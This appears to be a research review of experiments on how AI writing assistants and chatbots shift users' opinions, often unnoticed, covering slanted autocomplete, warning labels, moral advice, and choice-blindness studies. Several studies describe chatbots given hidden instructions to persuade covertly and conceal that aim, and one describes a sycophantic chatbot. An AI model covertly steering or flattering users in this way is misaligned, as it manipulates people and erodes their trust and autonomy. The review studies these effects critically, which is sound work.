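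Reading alone can move opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock pages of search results. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes closer to its stance than those who saw none. A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes more than one in the middle, which fits the idea that attention matters.

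The people who accepted no suggestions selected themselves, so they are an imperfect test of whether reading suggestions is enough to shift opinions. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably started further from the assistant's side than the average participant. Finding them closer to it than the control group would then be stronger evidence of influence than it appears. But others may also have ignored the tool, such as fluent writers who already favoured testing and had plenty to say.

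The comparison does not rule out any of the three accounts of how writing changes views. Dissonance and self-perception both start from what a person has written, so a shift among people who accepted no suggestions seems hard for them to explain. This is a problem only if those people's essays did not lean towards the assistant's view, and the reanalysis by Bhat and colleagues suggests that suggestions can influence text that writers compose themselves. Biased scanning explains the shift more easily, since people can keep thinking about arguments they rejected, but its defenders would need to explain why a list of the same arguments had less effect. People may have forgotten some of the listed arguments by the time they finished writing. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, and named the same three possibilities.

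Randomly preventing some participants from accepting suggestions would not fully separate these accounts, because those participants could still paraphrase them. Researchers would also need to measure how far each essay leaned.

### Other explanations for the shift

Participants sometimes guess what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. When Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they thought the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Such guesses seem unlikely to explain the whole ten-point rise in favourable answers, because about ten in every fourteen of these people would have had to change their answer to please the researchers. Jakesch and colleagues also argue that most users did not notice the assistant's opinion and so could not have been trying to match it, but this relies on users' reports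 of what they noticed.

Williams-Ceci's team hid the key question among questions on unrelated topics. The warnings in their second experiment also help check whether participants shifted their opinions to please the researchers. Anyone trying to please them would probably take a warning that the tool was biased as a sign that they were supposed to resist it, but the warned participants' opinions still shifted.

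A wish to appear consistent is harder to rule out. Someone who has just written an essay against the death penalty may choose a matching answer in the survey even though her opinion has not changed. Both studies measured opinions soon after the writing task, so they cannot separate this from a real change of mind. A second survey some weeks later would help, because people would have less reason to match an essay they barely remembered. It would also show how long the shifts last, which neither study measured. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their participants was probably temporary.

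Paid participants are also unusual writers. The social media study paid $1.50 for about six minutes' work, which gave people a reason to finish quickly and little reason to care how the post turned out. Someone writing under her own name to people she knows might be choosier about suggestions, which could weaken the assistant's influence. But she might also use the same assistant every day for years, whereas each participant used it once, and longer use could strengthen its influence. The experiments do not show which difference matters more.

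The two studies are also not fully independent. They share four authors, and the reanalysis by Bhat and colleagues uses data from the first study. The second study is still a replication, since it found the same effect with new participants, new topics and newer models, but a separate team using its own software could provide a stronger one.

### Whether warnings help

Neither a warning before the task nor a debriefing after it reduced the shift in participants' opinions. Williams-Ceci had expected a warning to work because her first experiment suggested that people rarely recognised the assistant's bias, and because similar messages had helped people resist misinformation.

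How far this result generalises depends on the warning's content, which news reports describe differently. Naaman told Scientific American that the team had said the AI would be biased, but the article itself mentions a warning about misinformation. Science News compares the message to the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which gives a writer very little idea of what to look out for.

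In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any label, the chatbot moved participants' support by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, it moved support by 13.1 points. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide that goal. Their support moved by only 6.3 points. The label alone probably failed to reduce the shift because at least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they were talking to an AI.

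Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested whether the plain label's effect was small enough to disregard. A statistically insignificant result can mean either that a warning has no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. They therefore decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points as practically equivalent to none. The 90% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from about −2.0 to 2.1 points. Because the whole range lay within the limit, they could conclude that any effect of the label was small, not just that they had failed to detect one.

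For a rough calculation of what the second autocomplete experiment could have shown, suppose that the researchers split the 1,097 participants evenly into four groups, that changes in opinion had a standard deviation of one point, and that the assistant moved both warned and unwarned users by 0.45 points. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of the warning would then run from about −0.17 to 0.17 points. That would rule out a benefit of more than 0.2 points, which is what halving the shift would require, but not the 0.15 points from cutting it by a third. On these assumptions, the experiment would be good evidence that this warning did not work as well as the detailed disclosure did with a chatbot, but it would not show that the warning was useless.

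In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less and see it as less objective. Its estimated effect on their belief that they were in the right was small (d = −0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.03). But that interval includes reductions larger than 0.15, which the researchers had set as the smallest effect that would matter, so the paper's title overstates the result on this measure. A stronger warning, which added that such chatbots can harm relationships, clearly failed to meaningfully increase people's willingness to repair the conflict, since the interval for that effect (−0.12 to 0.09) excludes a benefit of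 0.15.

These experiments concern conversations, and a person writing an essay may be too busy to use even a detailed warning. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings need to appear alongside the suggestions. A debriefing after the essay is at a disadvantage because the writer has already put the arguments together and can only try to correct for them.

### Assistants without a deliberate slant

Researchers deliberately slanted the assistants in these experiments. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out what was possible, and expected most real assistants to have a less definite slant. Several recent studies compare slanted assistants with neutral ones or test ordinary models, but they measure what people write rather than what they think afterwards.

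In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate, using biographies that differed only in the person's name and pronouns. Some students worked with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to follow gender stereotypes. In their plans, the share of sentences describing the graduate as independent and driven was 24 percentage points higher for men than for women. The gap was 12 points among students who wrote alone and 3 points among those who used a neutral chatbot. The larger gap therefore came from the chatbot's slant rather than from AI help in general, although its exact size is uncertain because each group had only about 40 students.

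Assistants do not always change what people write. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wambsganss and colleagues in which AI help with peer reviews left no detectable gender bias in students' work, probably because the assistant's suggestions contained none. They also cite a 2026 study by Baumler and Daumé in which people co-writing stories kept to stereotypes even when the tool suggested single words that went against them. A single word may not be enough to change a story the writer already has in mind.

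Ordinary models can also change the opinion in a text without being told to. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) gives the example of a post that mocked alarm about melting ice and ended with the hashtag "climatechangehoax". A small language model rewrote it to call the thinning of Arctic ice alarming and end with "ClimateAction". A user would presumably notice that reversal, but smaller changes are easier to miss. Mehrotra (2026), in *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions*, reports on a study in which AI tools consistently nudged posts towards one side of a debate even when told to preserve their meaning.

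In the largest of these studies, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Writers left most of these versions unchanged, editing only 23%, and mostly lightly. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better. Yet readers who did not know which version was which judged writers to be more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points, when they read the AI version.

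Most writers had said they would not want an assistant to make their views look more extreme. To test whether writers were simply unaware that AI tends to do this, Röttger and colleagues showed some of a further 669 writers a notice saying so. The notice had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. The exaggeration did fall by more than half when the researchers had the model generate several versions and picked the one they predicted would stay closest to the writer's own stance. But writers then preferred the AI version in 49% of cases rather than 59%, perhaps because it also made them sound less confident and less clear.

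In another study, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), ordinary assistance made writing more neutral. People wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among those who relied heavily on a language model than among those who had none. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because they used different questions and tasks, and one used human readers to judge the texts while the other used a language model.

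If writers' opinions shift towards the text they have approved, as the experiments with slanted assistants suggest, an ordinary assistant's effect would depend on how it changes each person's text. An assistant that exaggerates people's views would push supporters and opponents of a policy further apart, and one that hedges those views would bring them closer together. The average opinion might hardly change in either case, so an experiment that compared only group averages could miss the shift.

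## Experiments with chatbots that advise or argue, in the laboratory and in daily use

People who ask a chatbot for advice know they have received it, whereas writers may hardly notice half a sentence of autocomplete. People who ask for advice should therefore have a better chance of telling whether it influenced them. Several experiments have compared what people say about a chatbot's influence with how much their judgements changed. The two matched in some experiments but not in others.

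### Moral advice that pointed either way

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, tested advice from ChatGPT three weeks after its release. They asked the chatbot several times, in different words, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers then took six of these answers and showed one to each of 1,851 Americans recruited online.

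Participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger. Some participants learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others read the same advice attributed to a "moral advisor".

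The advice shifted judgements in both versions. A follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), gives the percentages for the bridge dilemma. Among people who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% approved of pushing the stranger when the advice favoured the sacrifice, and 25% when it opposed it. Among those told that the advice came from the moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. The advisor's larger effect could be due to chance.

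Afterwards, 80% of participants said that they would have made the same judgement without the advice. That figure alone does not show that anyone was wrong. If 100 people read ChatGPT's advice to push and 100 read its advice not to, 63 of the first group and 25 of the second would approve of pushing. Because the advice was assigned at random, about the same number in each group would have approved without it. The advice must therefore have changed at least 38 of the 200 judgements, or 19%. It may have changed more, but the 20% of participants who admitted an influence are not obviously too few.

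Krügel and colleagues found better evidence by using the replies to work out how each participant thought she would have judged without advice. If the people swayed by the advice had said so, these hypothetical judgments would have been about the same whichever advice people had read. But the judgments still tended to agree with the advice, in both dilemmas and with both sources. Some participants had apparently adopted a randomly chosen position and believed that they would have held it anyway.

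Participants were less confident about other people. Only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgement without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. This fits the bias blind spot, and the hypothetical answers suggest that at least part of the gap arises because people underestimate the advice's effect on themselves.

### Who was left in the analysis

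These results describe only 767 of the 1,851 participants. At the end of the survey, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about who had given the advice and which side it had taken, and Krügel and colleagues dropped the 59% who got either one wrong. This was meant to remove people who had not read the advice, since their judgements reveal little about how people respond to it. But the questions came after the moral judgement, so dropping people based on their answers can distort the results.

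Suppose that 200 people are shown advice but don't read it, half of them advice in favour of the sacrifice and half advice against. In each group, 50 people approve of the sacrifice and 50 disapprove, and everyone later guesses that the advice agreed with them. The analysis keeps only those who guess correctly, which leaves the 50 who approved and were shown advice in favour, and the 50 who disapproved and were shown advice against. The advice would then appear to have determined all 100 judgements, although it influenced none of them. These people would also truthfully say that they would have judged the same without it, and the researchers would count their answers as mistakes.

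Real participants were surely not all like this, and they also had to name the source correctly. But with so many people excluded, even a modest amount of guessing could make the advice look more influential, and people look less aware of its influence, than they really were. Results for all 1,851 people would avoid this problem, although inattentive participants would make the effect look smaller than it is for people who read the advice.

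The rule may also have excluded some of the most relevant people. Someone who reads the advice, adopts its conclusion and forgets who gave it would fail the question about the source, and may be especially likely to think of the conclusion as her own.

### Advice without reasons

To test whether the chatbot's arguments explain why people followed it, Krügel and colleagues repeated the bridge version in May 2023 with two of the original answers. Some participants read a whole answer, and others read only its recommendation, without the arguments. The analysis covers 1,269 people who passed the same two questions, so guessing could have affected these results too.

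Participants followed ChatGPT's advice no more often when it gave reasons. With reasons, 70% of participants advised to push approved of pushing, compared with 27% of those advised not to. Without reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%. The moral advisor's arguments made no detectable difference either. Participants did find ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it came with reasons, rating it 3.95 rather than 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6.

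Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any way out of it and find a justification afterwards. Among participants who followed the advice, those who believed it came from ChatGPT attributed less moral authority to its source than did those who believed it came from the advisor. Yet they rated the same advice as more plausible (4.31 versus 3.79 when it included arguments). The researchers interpret this to mean that ChatGPT's followers could not justify their choice as deference to an authority, so they credited the quality of the advice instead.

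That would be confabulation, but the evidence for it is indirect. Participants chose whether to follow the advice, so those who followed ChatGPT may have differed from those who followed the advisor. The label could also have changed how plausible the advice seemed from the start, perhaps because people expected less from a chatbot.

The follow-up does make one innocent explanation of the earlier denials less convincing. Participants might have thought they would have reached the same judgement anyway because they would have come up with ChatGPT's argument themselves. But a bare recommendation, with no argument, moved people just as much. Those people must have supplied any reasons for their judgement themselves, which could make the judgement feel like their own.

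Neither experiment recorded what people thought before they read the advice. Many had probably never considered whether to push a stranger off a bridge, so the advice may have helped them form a judgement rather than change one.

### When people's reports match the measured change

In one experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 120 people watched dots move across a screen for one second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They did 30 rounds alone as a baseline, then 30 rounds with each of three simple programs that the researchers described as AI algorithms. One program was always right. Another overestimated the percentage by about 25 points on average. The third made errors of about the same size, but in both directions.

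People gave their own estimate before they saw the program's, so they could not copy it, but their estimates gradually shifted toward the program's bias. They overestimated the percentage by 2.7 points on average while working with the biased program, compared with 0.6 points when working alone. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

At the end, participants rated how much each program had influenced their responses, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). They rated the accurate program's influence about one point higher than the biased program's. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two programs influenced participants equally, and conclude that people were unaware of how strongly the biased program affected them.

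The calculation compares a gain in accuracy with an increase in bias, so "equally large" depends on how one converts the two into common units. Comparing the noisy program with the biased one is simpler. People rated the noisy program's influence only about 0.2 points lower, a difference that chance could explain, even though only the biased program caused a detectable drift in their estimates.

Participants may have been reporting how useful each program seemed. They may also have understood the question differently from the researchers. In every round they decided how much weight the program should have in a joint answer, so someone who gave the accurate program more weight could truthfully say it had influenced her responses more.

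Participants' reports of the AI's influence matched the measured changes in their views much better in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. In that experiment, 304 Americans used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how much they believed a factual claim or agreed with an opinion. They then read an AI-generated response, rated the statement again and rated on the same scale how much the AI had influenced their final answer. Each person did this for 24 statements. The researchers varied how much evidence the responses contained and how confident they sounded.

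| Type of statement or response | Average shift towards the AI's position | Average reported influence |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 15.4 | 66.6 |
| Opinions | 10.9 | 54.5 |
| Hedged responses | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| Neutral responses | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| Confident responses | 13.2 | 61.9 |

Where people moved further on average, they also reported more influence. Responses with more evidence increased both movement and reported influence, and people who started out more certain showed less of both. Confident responses were a partial exception. They increased reported influence and led people to move the slider further than hedged responses did, but did not make people detectably more likely to change sides.

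The two columns measure different things, so a reported influence of 54.5 and a shift of 10.9 points do not mean that people overestimated the AI's effect. The match is also between averages, and someone who knew only that facts are easier to settle than opinions could have predicted part of it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed testing whether an outsider could make such a prediction when reports seem to show self-knowledge.

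The experiment also made accurate reports unusually easy. When participants answered for the second time, a mark on the slider showed their first answer, so they could see how far they had moved. They had also read only one thing between the two answers. Even so, in 9.8% of cases people misidentified which side the AI had taken.

### Personalised advice and chatbots that give ground

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) found that reports and decisions also moved together in a longer conversation. The researchers asked 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. Participants then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, and ranked them again. The model argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance, whatever the participant thought.

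For half the participants, the model connected its arguments to personal details such as their job, age, income and values. Of these people, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others, and they moved further towards the model's ranking. They also said the model influenced them more. But their ratings of the model's correctness, intelligence and trustworthiness were not detectably higher, so a researcher who used those ratings to measure influence would have missed the effect.

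Participants may have inferred that the model influenced them rather than noticed it happening. Those who received personalised arguments could tell that the model was using information about them, and may have assumed that tailored advice has more effect. They could also see their original ranking next to the model's throughout the conversation. Personalisation did not increase the model's influence on every measure. Participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company moved towards the model's ranking by about the same amount with and without personal details.

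A chatbot can also change its position during a conversation, and users can misjudge how far. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had people debate a controversial topic for at least ten minutes with a chatbot set up to disagree with them, while a control group read a single opposing statement. On a five-point scale, ratings changed by 0.87 points among participants who debated a standard chatbot, 0.93 points among those whose chatbot had information about them, and 0.75 points in the control group. Chance could explain these differences.

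However, the researchers counted movement in either direction as change. A participant who became more opposed to the chatbot's view raised the average as much as one who moved toward it, so the result does not rule out some persuasion.

The chatbots moved further than the people did, by 1.2 points in the standard version and 1.5 in the personalised one, and mostly towards the user's side. Jiang and colleagues also asked participants how similar the two positions had been at the start and at the end. Compared with the control group, the gap between the user and the standard chatbot narrowed by 44% of the scale's length, but by only 29% judging by participants' answers. The comparison is rough because the researchers used a five-point scale for the first measurement and a nine-point scale for the second. But if users underestimate how far a chatbot has moved towards them, they may mistake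 its eventual agreement for independent support. Their opinion could then become firmer without their knowing why, and a study that measured only movement towards the chatbot's original side would not detect this.

People's reports matched the measured effects best where they could see their earlier answer beside the new one and the influence came from a single message or conversation. The match was poor in the dots experiment, where a bias built up over many rounds, and in the first trolley experiment, where participants had no earlier answer to compare with. This roughly fits Ericsson and Simon's account of verbal reports. However, the experiments also differ in topics, questions and measures. Showing the earlier answer to a random half of participants would test whether seeing it improves the match.

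### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and ensured that participants received the advice. Velez and colleagues instead built a chatbot service with features such as web search and voice conversations, and let people decide what to use it for. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences. Everyone used the service for four weeks before the experiment began, and their average trust in it rose slightly over that time, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

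The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group of 1,422 used a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to every citizen. The instruction allowed only a sentence or two of argument, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other 1,738 people used an ordinary version, and 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. All participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

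The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for the open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from almost zero to 0.069, so the effect may be real but is small. Surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign that one was building up. The researchers also treated a question about a payment of $1,500 a month as an imaginary referendum. The open conversation shifted 21% of votes, and the covert arguments shifted about 1%, with an interval from −1.6% to 3.7%.

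The effect was small partly because the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions about the economy to everyone's version of the service. By the end, 40% of the treated group had never seen basic income mentioned.

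### Estimating the effect on people who met the argument

An average over the whole treated group understates the argument's effect on the people who encountered it. But comparing only those people with the control group would be misleading, because people who talk to a chatbot about jobs and taxes may differ from people who ask it for recipes, and their opinions on basic income might change for other reasons.

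Velez and colleagues avoided this by using the random assignment. Among people who completed the final survey, assignment to the covert version raised by 51 percentage points the share who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. If the covert version could change opinions only through such conversations, the whole average effect of 0.034 SD must have come from this 51% of the group. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives the average effect on these people, which the researchers report as 0.068 SD, calculated from unrounded figures (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.136).

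The method also requires that assignment to the covert version made nobody less likely to meet the argument, which is easy to accept here. The assumption that assignment changed opinions only through the argument is less secure. Some users saw hedged mentions of basic income that did not count as arguing for the assigned side. If those mentions also changed opinions, the calculation wrongly attributes their effect to users who met a real argument, and so overestimates the effect of a real argument.

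Even 0.068 SD is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rare exposure cannot be the whole explanation. The covert arguments were also short. In a typical conversation that raised basic income, the sentences that named it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people who had given the assistant an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert version moved opinions by 0.099 SD, whether or not the assistant used it. Among everyone who had given it an opening in the week before the survey, the effect was 0.059 SD. These people were not randomly selected, so the pattern is only suggestive.

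Repeated exposure did not visibly make the argument more persuasive. The researchers used each person's conversations before the experiment to predict how many openings they would provide. The third of the treated group with the most predicted openings encountered the argument 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the third with the fewest. The covert version moved opinions no further in the third with the most predicted openings than in the third with the fewest.

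### How much users noticed

Users of the covert version rated the service slightly higher than the control group did for "trying to persuade" them (0.128 SD) and for feeling biased (0.120 SD). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages and trusted it about as much as the control group did. The open conversation had much larger effects, 1.55 SD for trying to persuade and 1.28 SD for bias.

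The covert version was much harder to notice, but it also changed opinions much less. Both versions increased the impression of persuasion about four times as much as they moved opinions. The covert estimates are too uncertain to be strong evidence that the ratios match, but they don't suggest that hiding the aim produced more opinion change for the same increase in the impression of persuasion.

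All these questions were about the service, so the answers show whether users noticed the slant but not whether they noticed a change in their own opinions. Participants had also agreed at the start to a study in which they might see persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

### Weak influence or a restrained test

Velez and colleagues conclude that effective covert persuasion is difficult. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, and users would be more likely to notice and leave. The researchers had also made persuasion easier than it would normally be by choosing an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions and which comes up naturally in talk about work and money. Abortion appeared in 0.04% of conversations on the service and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for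 economic problems, and views on abortion and immigration are probably harder to change.

Other features of the experiment also limited the effect. The assistant argued only briefly, for one opinion on one issue, and it was instructed to do so rather than trained to be persuasive. Participants had used it for only a month when the arguments began. A company could instead slant a chatbot's answers on many subjects, but outsiders who compared its answers over time would then have more chances to detect the slant.

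A pilot on the same service suggests that a hidden slant can shift opinions considerably more when the conversation is already about the subject. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Some used a version with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, while others used one instructed to give a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one, about five times the effect of the covert arguments on basic income. The difference was still 0.10 SD three weeks later, but after about nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, too small to detect.

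The researchers did not preregister the pilot, and they regard it as closer to open persuasion because they set the topic. But the slant was hidden, as in the autocomplete experiments. The pilot and the main experiment differed mainly in how much the assistant had to say on the subject and whether the user was already thinking about it.

The field experiment is therefore good evidence that a company would gain little by having its chatbot slip a political opinion into conversations about other things. It is much weaker evidence about slanted answers to questions that people ask. A slant from training could affect an assistant's answers whenever a user raised the subject, without the assistant having to bring it up.

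### What records of real conversations can show

Companies can measure how often users provide such openings from their own records. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, during the midterm election campaign. About 5.75% of the conversations, or more than 14,000, touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01%, or about 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation.

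Such figures measure only opportunities for influence. An early 2026 analysis of disempowerment patterns in Claude conversations set out to study influence more directly by looking for users who adopted the assistant's judgements. Records like these have an advantage over experiments because the users brought their own problems and weren't paid to talk.

Suppose a woman describes a quarrel with her sister, the assistant calls the sister manipulative, and the woman replies that this is exactly right. The record shows that she accepted the judgement. But she may have thought so for years and chosen details that would lead the assistant to agree. Without a record of what she thought beforehand or a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the assistant changed her mind, strengthened a view she already had or only put it into words.

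Apparent changes of mind during a conversation can also mislead. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to classify how participants' positions changed from message to message, and found that people shifted most readily early in the debate. Yet their final ratings had changed little more than those of people who had not debated. Someone may concede a point to keep a discussion going and return to her original view by the end. An analyst with only the transcript could count the concession as influence.

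Whether the woman noticed the assistant's influence is even harder to establish. If she never mentions it, she may not have noticed, or she may have seen no reason to tell a chatbot. If she thanks the assistant for changing her mind, she has noticed something, but people also give credit to influences that had no effect.

To find out whether people notice these shifts and attribute them to the chatbot, researchers would have to ask users about their views before and after the conversation, and about what they think caused any change. Velez and colleagues came close by combining conversation records with weekly opinion surveys. But regularly asking people about one policy may make them more watchful when a chatbot brings it up, so the surveys could reduce the unawareness that researchers want to study.

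## Choice blindness: defending opinions one never gave

Researchers can rarely prove that a particular user is wrong about what influenced her, but choice blindness experiments can reveal such errors in one person. The researcher secretly changes a person's choice or answer, presents it to her as her own and asks her to explain it. If she does, the reasons she gives cannot be what led her to it, because her original response was different. Nisbett and Wilson, by contrast, had to infer such errors by comparing groups.

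### Switching the photograph

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced the method with a card trick. The experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one she found more attractive. He then laid the photographs face down, slid one across the table and asked her to pick it up and say why she had chosen it. On some rounds he had hidden a second card behind each photograph, and the card he slid over showed the face she had rejected, while his sleeve covered the one she had chosen.

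Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces. The experimenter switched three of them, and asked for reasons on those three and on three unswitched pairs. The researchers counted a switch as detected during the task if the participant showed that they had noticed it. Everyone was also interviewed at the end, to count people who had noticed something but not mentioned it.

Participants detected 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including those they reported in the interviews, the total was no more than 26%. That total is somewhat inflated, because someone who catches one switch starts watching for others. Participants detected more switches when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but even then, with two clearly different faces, they caught no more than 27% at the time. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, participants detected 34% of switches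 between neutral faces, during the task or afterwards, but only 18% of switches between sad ones.

Raters who did not know which choices had been switched found the reasons given for switched choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those given for real ones. Some participants clearly confabulated, praising a feature that only the switched face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example mentioning a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Many gave reasons that could have fitted either face. So people who fail to report a switch are not always inventing reasons for it.

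*The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) adds that before revealing the trick, the experimenters asked participants whether they would notice if someone swapped their preferred face for the other one, and almost everyone said yes.

### From faces to moral and political opinions

The psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected in 2006 that people don't care much which of two strangers is more attractive, and suggested trying the method on moral questions. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg did so in 2012 with a trick clipboard, which Strandberg describes in his thesis. Participants rated how far they agreed with moral statements on two pages. Some statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed statements with the opposite meaning.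 Someone who had strongly agreed that buying sex is morally "reprehensible" where prostitution is legal now appeared to have strongly agreed that it is "defensible".

Participants then read aloud and explained three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that they detected between 33% and 50% of the reversals at the time. That is well above the rate for faces, but many people still argued against a moral position they had endorsed minutes earlier. Those who objected typically thought they had made a mistake themselves, so later studies mostly describe people as "correcting" a false answer rather than detecting it.

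*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of the method on voters during Sweden's 2010 general election campaign. People in Malmö and Lund stated how they intended to vote and rated 12 statements on which the left-wing and right-wing coalitions disagreed, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased". While each of 113 participants filled in the form, the experimenter filled in an identical one with answers that favoured the other side, then secretly stuck it over the original. Another 47 people kept their real answers.

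The experimenter had altered about seven answers per person and asked each participant to explain about four of them. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they were asked to explain. Almost half corrected none, and only one person suspected that the researchers had changed her form. The experimenter then counted the answers on each side. For 92% of participants, the total favoured the side they had originally opposed, and all of them accepted it as their own. Their acceptance adds little to the evidence from the low correction rate, because someone who has accepted several false answers has no reason to dispute an accurate count that includes them.

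Afterwards, voting intentions had moved 15.9 points on a 100-point scale towards the false total, compared with 1.7 points towards the true total in the control group. One in ten participants switched from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other, and another 19% went from firm support to undecided. The 48% of participants described in the abstract as willing to consider changing sides include the 12% who were undecided both before and after. The researchers explained the trick straight afterwards, so the experiment could not show how long the changes would have lasted.

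False answers do not always affect related opinions. Strandberg also describes two experiments during the 2016 American presidential election, in which researchers moved participants' most extreme ratings of Hillary Clinton's and Donald Trump's leadership qualities towards the middle. Most of them then explained why they were so open-minded, and one Trump supporter said, "I'd like to think I'm a little moderate." But the participants' overall ratings of the candidates did not differ from those of a control group.

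### Shifts that lasted a week

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether such changes last by waiting a week before telling participants about the trick. In their first experiment, 140 people recruited at Lund University used a tablet to rate 12 political statements on a scale from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). One statement was that the state should take over schools from local councils. The experimenter then went through four answers with each participant. The software had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, to a random point between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85.

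Half the participants only read each statement aloud and said what their answer meant, for example that they agreed to some extent. The other half also explained why they held that view. All participants could change an answer by pressing a button. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later, mixed in with new ones. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people.

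Participants accepted 51.6% of 277 false answers in the first experiment and 49.6% of 464 in the second. The software chose at random which of the four answers to alter, so comparing altered with unaltered answers isolates the effect of the alteration. A few minutes later, the altered answers had moved towards the false position by about 13 points more than the unaltered ones in the first experiment and about 12 in the second. After a week, the differences were about 5 and 7 points.

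These averages include the false answers that people corrected, which had little effect. Answers that people accepted moved much further, as the researchers' combined analysis of both experiments shows:

| What the participant did with the false answer | Shift towards it after a few minutes | Shift after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it and only acknowledged it | 20 points | 10 points |
| Accepted it and gave reasons | 30 points | 20 points |
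| Corrected it, having only acknowledged their answers | 3 points | 2 points |
| Corrected it, having been asked for reasons | 4 points | 2 points |

Many people who accepted a false answer changed sides. In the first experiment, their view was on the other side of the midpoint from their original answer in 73% of these cases a few minutes later, and in 41% after a week. In the second experiment, the figures were 67% and 47%. Unaltered answers crossed the midpoint in only 11% to 17% of cases.

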